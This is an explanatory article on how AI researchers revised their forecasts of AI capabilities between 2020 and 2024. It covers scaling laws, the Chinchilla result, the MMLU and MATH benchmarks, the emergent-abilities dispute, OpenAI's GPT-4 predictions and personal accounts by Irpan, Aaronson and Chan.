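# How AI researchers' forecasts changed between 2020 and 2024

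## What was being forecast, and what researchers expected in 2020

An AI forecast gives the probability that artificial intelligence systems will be able to do something by a certain date, in terms that someone can later check. Between 2020 and 2024, many AI researchers moved their forecasts for image, language and reasoning capabilities earlier, and several of them explained why in writing. Surveys showed the same shift. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the year by which researchers as a group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

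### How a language model works

Most of the revisions concern language models, which are programs that predict text. A developer gathers a very large body of writing and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The predictions are useless at first. After each batch, the training procedure compares them with the tokens that actually followed, then slightly adjusts numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that the correct tokens would have received higher probabilities. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The average error of the predictions is called the loss, and training lowers it through many thousands of these adjustments.

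The model at the centre of the debate in 2020 was GPT-3, from the company OpenAI. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it about 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and trained it on 300 billion tokens. Those two numbers are enough to work out the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training took. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that the model processes. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token:

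training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-2 had needed roughly a hundredth of that.

After training, the model's parameters stay fixed. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model extends it one token at a time. Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a model to do a particular task well usually had to train it further on thousands of examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues showed that a prompt containing a few solved examples (typically 10 to 100) could often replace fine-tuning. This is called few-shot prompting. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains an instruction but no examples. The same model can score quite differently with the two methods, so a forecaster predicting "the best score" needs to specify which methods count.

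### Two tests: MMLU and MATH

Researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, so that they can compare systems built years apart. The two benchmarks that matter most for the forecasts of this period both came from a group led by Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75. To test a model, the researchers put up to five solved questions from the same subject into the prompt, add the new question, and count the letter from A to D with the highest probability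 as the model's answer. Random guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, online crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts, each in their own field, would reach about 89.8%.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 5,000 reserved for testing. In one problem, Tom has six marbles. Three are yellow and look exactly alike, and the other three are red, green and blue. The model must work out how many different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellow marbles, which is one group, or two marbles of different colours, which gives six more, so the answer is 7. The model has to write its answer in a marked box rather than choose from a list of options. A program then compares that answer with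 the correct one, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.5 for 1/2, and gives no marks for the reasoning.

Guessing therefore rarely helps on MATH. Six university students tried 20 of the problems, with an hour and no calculator. The one who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The sample was small, but both students did far better than the best model, which solved 6.9%. A score of 30% is five points above chance on MMLU, but on MATH in 2021 it would have been more than four times the best model's score.

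### How to read a forecast

Forecasts about AI come in two forms. Score forecasts predict a score on a given date, such as the best MATH accuracy on 30 June 2022. Milestone forecasts predict when something will be achieved, such as the year by which there is a 50% chance of human-level AI. Anyone can usually check a score forecast within a few years. Milestone forecasts often look decades ahead, so for now readers can mostly track how they change. A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about progress will predict a higher score for the same date or an earlier year for the same milestone.

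Careful forecasters state a spread of possibilities instead of a single number. Take an invented case. The best model scores 20% on some benchmark today, and a forecaster gives these figures for the best score one year from now:

| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the benchmark | 22% | 27% | 32% | 40% | 60% |

A percentile is the chance, in the forecaster's opinion, that the result will be at or below the figure beneath it. This forecaster sees a 5% chance of a score of 22% or less, and a 75% chance of 40% or less. The 50th percentile, 32%, is the median, so the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below it. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, or from 22% to 60%, which leaves a 5% chance at each end. It extends much further above the median than below it because the forecaster thinks a sudden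 jump is more plausible than no progress.

Suppose the score turns out to be 65%. The forecaster had given a score that high less than a one-in-twenty chance. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen) should see about one result in ten fall outside a 90% interval. Three misses out of four would be much stronger evidence, but the misses may not be independent, because a single advance can raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

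The same reading applies to years. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of reaching some milestone by 2047 is also giving a 50% chance that it will be reached later or never. Newspaper summaries tend to report this wrongly as a prediction that the milestone will be reached in 2047.

### What the milestones mean

Three milestones recur in these forecasts, and people often treat them as one. The surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where the only qualification is being human.

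Other surveys use the same term for a less demanding standard. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), most respondents were given a definition that required machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Those who had answered an earlier survey were given the stricter definition, which covered every task.

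Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined even more loosely. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the modern name to Shane Legg, who suggested it in 2001 without knowing that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a page of competing definitions. OpenAI's definition requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and press reports from December 2024 describe a contract with Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses an approach from psychology, comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas such as memory and reasoning. GPT-4 scores 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scores 57%.

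Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is as large as that of the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this definition is based on impact, while most of the others are based on capability. Transformative AI could come before HLMI if machines that still fail at many jobs speed up science and industry enough, or well after HLMI if firms and governments are slow to use what is already feasible.

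The 2023 survey shows how much the wording matters. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Yet the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents asked about full automation had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed how difficult they thought it would be. The two sets of questions also differed in other small ways.

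Two terms with nearly the same meaning can produce forecasts 69 years apart in one survey, so we learn very little from the fact that one person's date for transformative AI is earlier than another's date for HLMI. It is more useful to compare answers to the same question at different times.

### The results that forecasters reacted to

Most of the revisions refer back to a short run of results, nearly all of them from OpenAI or Google.

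| Date | Result | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | One model can do many language tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| January 2021 | DALL-E (OpenAI) | A model can draw pictures to match a written caption |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting (Google) | Models solve more reasoning problems when they write out intermediate steps |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | A model of 540 billion parameters brings further gains, including on multi-step problems |
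| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Pictures from captions become detailed and often realistic |
| June 2022 | Minerva (Google) | PaLM, with further training on mathematical and scientific text, solves about half of MATH |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A language model in the form of a chat service finds a mass public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | One model scores well on many professional and academic examinations |
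| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Training a model to reason at length before it answers raises scores in mathematics and coding |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI; announced, not yet released) | The same approach gives large further gains within months |

ChatGPT differs from the others because its novelty lay more in how many people used it than in what the model could do. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and early advocate of larger models, had predicted in his 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this the most important thing he got wrong.

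### Expectations in 2020

In 2020, image generators could already produce convincing portraits of people who do not exist. They worked best on the narrow category of pictures they were trained on, and none could reliably draw an arbitrary scene from a description. Language models had come further. Brown and colleagues had about 80 Americans try to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from human ones, and they were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But in longer passages GPT-3 repeated and contradicted itself, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It did little better than chance on a test of whether one sentence implies another.

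Researchers disagreed about whether larger models would also reason, and GPT-3's arithmetic gave both sides some evidence. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers without error and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but it got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. A person who understood carrying would not get so much worse with longer numbers. However, a version with 13 billion parameters got even two-digit sums right only half the time, so the larger size had clearly helped. Memorization didn't explain the results either, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the mistakes were failures to carry a one, which looks more like faulty calculation than faulty recall.

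Sceptics doubted that larger models and more data would help much. In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues cited a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of the model had recently raised the score by 1.5 points, and they concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3, ten times larger than the biggest model in that comparison, then beat the record by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. This refuted their argument about that test but left the general doubt unresolved. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, shared part of that doubt. They expected that predicting text alone would hit limits at some point, and thought that developers would need to add something else, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward) or images.

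Accounts of how the field received GPT-3 differ. Branwen, a partisan writing two years later, remembers "no fanfare and much scoffing" when the paper came out in May, but says opinions changed over the following half-year as people tried the model themselves. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which reports a discussion among researchers, is consistent with the change he describes. Participants found it remarkable that such abilities came from just a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3's size.

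The MMLU results gave forecasters little to go on. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The three smaller models, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what random guessing would score, while the largest scored 43.9%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the three smaller models would have predicted no progress. Training mattered as well as size. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on answering questions, scored 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it "unclear" whether building larger models would be enough to solve the test. The best estimate at the time was that a model ten times larger needed about five times as much text, and people have not written much about the more obscure of the test's 57 subjects.

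## What scaling laws predicted and what they left open

Loss gave forecasters a much steadier line to extend than MMLU scores did. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. They trained models with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. For a model with N parameters, given plenty of text and training time, they found:

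loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor changes the loss by the same proportion at any starting N. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Doubling the parameters lowers it by 5%.

Loss has a concrete meaning here. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so e^−loss is a kind of typical probability for the correct token. The formula then gives:

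| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

Only the first row lies within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. The other two are extrapolations.

They found similar laws for text and compute. Ten times as much text lowers the loss by about 20% when text is the bottleneck, and ten times the compute, spent as well as possible, lowers it by about 11%. The design of the network mattered surprisingly little, since changing its proportions at a fixed size moved the loss by only a few percent. A forecaster could therefore get from a future computing budget to an expected loss without guessing what engineers would invent. (Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, also from 2020, made a bolder link from compute to ability.)

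Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves had to flatten somewhere. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so the loss can't keep falling toward zero as their formula implies. At large scales, their law for compute also predicted a lower loss than their law for text allowed with the amount of text involved. They estimated that this contradiction would appear at roughly 10¹² parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute.

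### How Chinchilla changed the advice

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large, with only 1.8 times as much text. In their fit, the part of the loss caused by short training fell by 83% for every tenfold increase in training steps, so longer training soon stopped being worth the extra compute. Developers largely followed this advice. Over the next two years, the largest models grew from 175 billion parameters to 530 billion, while most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

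Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. Working at DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, they trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula with a separate term for each:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. Training on ten times as much text cuts the third term by only 48%, so the term remains significant well past the point where it would be negligible under Kaplan's fit.

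DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the text, and called it Chinchilla. Putting both into the formula shows where Gopher was losing:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
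| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Even an infinitely large Gopher, trained on the same text, would have had a loss only 0.05 lower. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, including MMLU, where it scored 67.6% against 60.0%. The new advice was to increase model size and training text in equal proportion, which at Chinchilla's scale means about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, roughly twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

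Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to the schedule that sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each step of training. The schedule is fixed in advance, and the adjustments start large and end small. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and used the loss partway through to estimate what shorter training would achieve. But halfway through a long schedule the adjustments are still large, so the loss is higher than if the schedule had been planned to end there. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small, and the best trade-off shifts a little as models grow.

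The evidence for equal scaling is good but incomplete. Three ways of analysing the runs gave nearly the same answer, but Chinchilla and Gopher were the only comparable pair at large scale. The exact constants are less certain. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputes both the fitted values and the very narrow error margins that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for them.

Chinchilla meant that forecasters who had relied on the 2020 advice would have underestimated what a given computing budget could achieve. It also made parameter counts a poor measure of progress. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted that no model of PaLM's type would exceed its 540 billion parameters, and that later gains would come from training such models fully.

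### The same curves outside text

In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the pattern was peculiar to language. They turned small images, video clips, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems into sequences of tokens, and trained the same kind of network to predict each one. In every case the loss fell along a power law towards a floor:

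loss = floor + (N₀ / N)^α

The floor and the exponent α differed between domains. Increasing the parameters tenfold reduced the part of the loss above the floor by about 26% for 32-by-32-pixel images and by 42% for 8-by-8 images. Because the same architecture and nearly the same recipe worked in every domain, researchers who had taken GPT-3 as evidence only about language now had reason to expect similar progress in images and video.

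Two of the experiments also measured ability. In one, Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned the trained image models to classify images. The error rate fell smoothly as the models got larger, and it kept falling even when the loss on generating images was close to its lower limit. The last small reductions in loss evidently reflected a good deal of useful information.

The mathematics result was less encouraging. The researchers used a program to generate problems of set difficulty, trained models on levels 3 to 10, and tested them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they had learned the training problems better. A small model and a large model with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder levels. The problems were also routine exercises, very different from the competition problems in MATH.

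### From loss to ability

A forecaster can't tell from the loss of next year's model what that model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues made this point themselves, comparing loss to the size of an economy, whose smooth growth doesn't show which technologies will appear.

One reason is that small improvements compound. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, every step must be right, and the model's chance of getting a step right is the same each time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is that figure multiplied by itself ten times:

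| Accuracy per step | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten steps and a benchmark marks only the final answer. Improving a model's success rate on each step from 50% to 80% raises its score from about 0.1% to 11%, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 95% raises it to 60%. Someone watching only the score would see years of failure followed by sudden success. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but any task with a long chain of steps will behave somewhat like this.

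Models' answers can also change in distinct stages while the loss improves smoothly. Henighan and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes for 6 times 4. The smallest models gave more probability to small numbers near those in the question, somewhat larger ones spread it over multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. When asked for the first and the second president of the United States, mid-sized models put most of their probability on George Washington both times.

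A lower average loss doesn't guarantee improvement on every subject. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which models performed at about chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a test of short arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

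The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's basic design was at fault and proposed a different one. Then PaLM, with the same general design and roughly eight times the training compute of GPT-3, scored well above chance. People who had read GPT-3's failure as a limit of the approach were wrong, but they could not have known this from the scores of smaller models.

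A prompting technique can also start to help only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues found that asking LaMDA to write out intermediate steps (chain of thought) helped with mathematical word problems only once the model was trained with around 10²³ FLOP. A researcher who tried it on a small model would have reasonably concluded that it didn't work.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring gives a model no credit for getting four digits of a five-digit sum right, so it can hide steady improvement on the individual digits. Quanta Magazine explains that when the three researchers scored the digits instead, accuracy rose steadily with model size and the jump disappeared. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's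 institute for AI, that bigger models do perform better, but that there is no evidence so far that they are more than the sum of their parts.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even while scores were still at chance. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only picks from a few options, so errors can't compound across steps.

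Later work supports them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. The researchers counted correct answers and also measured the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability stayed flat until the model's training loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where scores still jump when answers can earn partial credit, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others.

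Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo were right about arithmetic and probably about many tasks like it, but their explanation doesn't cover everything. Some of Wei's jumps may also look sharper than they are because GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise across that gap would look like a leap. The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems to. Someone who wants to know when models will pass an exam cares about the score under the exam's own marking scheme, and a jump in that score is just as surprising if a smoother measure was rising all along. The smoother measure helps only if someone is tracking it and knows how it converts into marks. Wei and colleagues had such a measure for their six tasks and still couldn't use it to predict when the scores would start rising sharply.

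### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3, went far beyond what the scaling laws had measured. He argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales well, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to keep reducing the loss. On this view, general intelligence requires no undiscovered special ingredient.

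He argues that a model first learns the patterns that reduce the loss most, such as spelling, grammar and common facts. Reasoning only occasionally helps to predict the next token, so a model will memorise an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning. Once the model has learned the easier patterns, more and more of its remaining errors are ones that only understanding can fix.

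This would also explain why researchers can't use the loss curve to predict new abilities, since a new ability could change the loss too little to be visible. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and a model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by about 0.0002, while by Kaplan's formula, going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion lowers the loss by 0.38.

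The hypothesis therefore adds two assumptions to the laws. The first is that the curves continue far past the sizes anyone had measured, and the second is that lower loss brings general abilities, which the formulas do not cover. By 2022 Branwen could fairly write that the curves had not bent, and Word in Context was a good example of the second assumption holding up. But he had also predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by images altered to deceive them, and in a later note he marked this as still unproven. The hypothesis is hard to refute because it includes no dates. If an ability is missing, a believer can always say that the model is still too small.

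### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI tried to narrow the gap between predicting loss and predicting ability with GPT-4, released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of much smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict.

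Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI's researchers also recorded predictions for its results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python programs and a computer runs them to see whether they work. They based these predictions on models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which was a sensible choice given how steps compound. If a program needs ten correct steps, its success rate is the per-step rate to the tenth power, which can rise suddenly as the per-step rate improves. The logarithm of the success rate is ten times the logarithm of the per-step rate, so it rises more smoothly.

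The predictions were very accurate for the group of problems plotted in the report. But the method uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so it needs small models that succeed at least occasionally. It therefore works worst for abilities that small models lack altogether. The record of the predictions also comes from OpenAI itself.

The report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong trend. The model reads about a bet and must say whether taking it was a good decision. Risking a large sum for a small chance of winning five dollars is a bad bet, even if the person wins. But in all the examples in the prompt, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the result. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend, and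 most of the models tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) were nearly perfect at it.

### Predicting task scores from scale

Researchers have since tested how far ahead this kind of prediction works. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which was saved at many points during training. They gave the models 128 problems from MATH and 128 from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and let them try each one many times. They then fitted a curve of the same kind as OpenAI's:

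−log(success rate) = floor + constant / compute^α

Researchers tested the method by hiding the results of the model trained with the most compute and predicting them from models trained with less. On the word problems, the prediction was reliable only if those models included one with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With smaller models alone, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unstable. A factor of a hundred is roughly the gap in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the method can predict about one such generation ahead. Forecasters in 2020 were trying to predict several generations ahead, and extrapolating MATH scores did not give them accurate forecasts.

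The researchers also predicted the success rate from the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution written by someone else. This relation was steadier than the one based on compute, and hardly changed whether they fitted it to models close to the target or to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. However, its predictions were no more accurate overall, and a forecaster would still have to predict the probability itself.

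Even a good fit describes only one way of building models. The floor in the compute curve for GSM8K implies that Pythia-style training would never exceed a success rate of roughly 14% with a single attempt per problem, however much compute it used. Models built with other data and methods have done far better. The largest Pythia model also used less than a tenth of GPT-3's compute, so the hundredfold limit may not be the same for today's systems.

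Chance may also limit how well performance can be forecast. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained the same small model on addition, changing only the random numbers used in training. Some runs did much better than others, and the results formed two clusters even under a continuous measure of error. At such a scale, the average score would be a poor forecast because few runs land near it. A better forecast would give a probability for each cluster. Researchers can estimate those probabilities for small models by training hundreds of them. Developers usually train their largest models only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, so they can't estimate the probabilities for those models this way.

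## Researchers' own accounts of changing their forecasts

Researchers could not tell from a loss curve when models would be able to write code, explain jokes or solve puzzles. Most of those who changed their forecasts did so after seeing a model do something they had not expected. Several have since described how their views changed and why. Their accounts vary widely in precision. Alex Irpan published probabilities by year, while Douglas Hofstadter described little more than a feeling that something distant had come close.

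### Alex Irpan

Irpan was working on robot learning at Google when he wrote his two posts on AGI forecasts. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) gives his 2015 forecast alongside a new one, which he revised in the second post, in January 2024. He defines AGI each time as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work, so the figures are directly comparable.

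| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 | by 2028 |
| 25% | not given | not given | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | by 2070 |

His median moved by only five years in all and did not change after 2020, despite the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The early end of his forecast moved by seventeen years.

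Part of Irpan's 2020 change corrected a mistake unrelated to AI. His 2015 forecast put 10 percentage points of probability on the thirty years up to 2045, then 40 points on the next five. The probability per year therefore jumped from a third of a point to eight points, though he had no reason to expect anything special in 2045. He also noticed that the field had surprised him more often than he thought it should, in both directions. Learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster than he expected, while transfer learning (using what a model learned on one task to speed up another) had improved more slowly. He therefore spread his forecast over a wider range of years.

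Irpan changed his early dates because of results in both image and language research. In 2015, most successful image models learned from pictures that people had labelled by hand. Irpan had concluded that labelling would hold the field back, because a company can define a model ten times larger in a few lines of code but needs far more human work to get ten times as many labels. Then, within a few months of one another, several research groups published methods for learning useful features from unlabelled pictures. GPT-3 similarly learned from unlabelled text, on a much larger scale. Irpan writes that he had already changed his numbers before people started experimenting with GPT-3, and that GPT-3 prompted him to explain why, so it influenced his forecast less than the post's date might suggest.

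He gives two further reasons. First, researchers tend to judge how hard a problem is by how hard it feels with their current tools, but those tools keep improving. Improvements also multiply, so making ten separate parts of the research process 1.26 times better each gives a tenfold gain. Second, he came to think compute matters more. In 2015 he guessed that half of the progress toward AGI would come from more compute and half from better algorithms. By 2020 his estimate was 65% compute and 35% algorithms. This implies faster progress, because the number of researchers limits the supply of new ideas, while consumers worldwide pay for better hardware.

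None of this leads to a particular year, and Irpan says he chose the years by gut feeling. A reader in a LessWrong discussion headed *Alex Irpan* objected that a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 looks low if 65% of the improvement comes from compute and a dollar will buy 20 to 100 times as much compute by then. The objection is reasonable, but it can't be settled, because nobody has measured compute's share of the improvement and Irpan never said how much compute AGI would need.

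In his 2020 post, Irpan also described the most plausible route to early AGI, to test whether he could refute it. In this scenario, someone builds an app on a model of GPT-3's size or larger, customers pay for it, the revenue pays for more hardware to train larger models, and researchers converge on the few methods that improve with scale. He concluded that too many things had to go right. In 2024 he wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true", and he raised his estimate of compute's share of progress to 80%.

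He had also made a technical error. In 2020 he thought it would be very hard to make a next-word predictor act on a user's intentions. But developers could do this by fine-tuning a model on examples of instructions and good responses, using the same training objective as before. A model trained this way, about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, followed instructions better than the original GPT-3.

Irpan explains his unchanged median by saying that AGI will take a while if scaling stops working and won't take long if it keeps working. This isn't quite consistent. If he now thinks scaling is more likely to keep working, he should give a higher probability to AGI by 2045 as well as by 2028, unless he also thinks AGI would take longer than he previously expected if scaling stops working. Most likely he was using round numbers, and the median should have moved by a few years.

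### Scott Aaronson and Lawrence Chan

Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing. In 2009 he told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, that superhuman AI might plausibly take thousands of years and that his "uncertainty was in the exponent". He changed his mind at some point during the pandemic, when he saw what GPT-3 and similar models could do, and he later took a two-year position at OpenAI to work on safety. In his December 2023 post *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that he should have taken seriously the possibility of AI changing civilisation within the next decade, but he gives no new probability.

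He thinks his mistake was to demand evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same. He doesn't think he missed a trend he should have seen. He argues that researchers still have no theory that predicts which abilities will appear at which scale.

A small calculation supports him. Suppose someone about as uncertain as Aaronson claimed to be thinks human-level AI is equally likely to take 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. That person gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within a century. If the probability is spread evenly over the same logarithmic scale, the chance within the first fifteen years is about 6%. That would justify some attention, but in practice Aaronson treated his stated ignorance as a confident forecast that nothing would happen soon.

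He also recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying.

Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen the boom, and several well-known researchers replied that they had not. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said he had not foreseen it in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, said that the theory of 2010 made such progress look impossible with any method then in sight. He thought the field had overestimated both its own theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Other readers had not changed their minds. Mark Srednicki, a physicist, saw no sign that human-level AI was close and pointed out that ChatGPT still couldn't multiply.

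Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, started his PhD in 2018. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, he writes that his median forecast for human-level AI at that time would "probably" have been 2050 to 2060, and that he now thinks it will probably arrive by 2035. He had expected advanced systems to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches explicitly through possible moves. He also thought that AGI needed many new fundamental insights.

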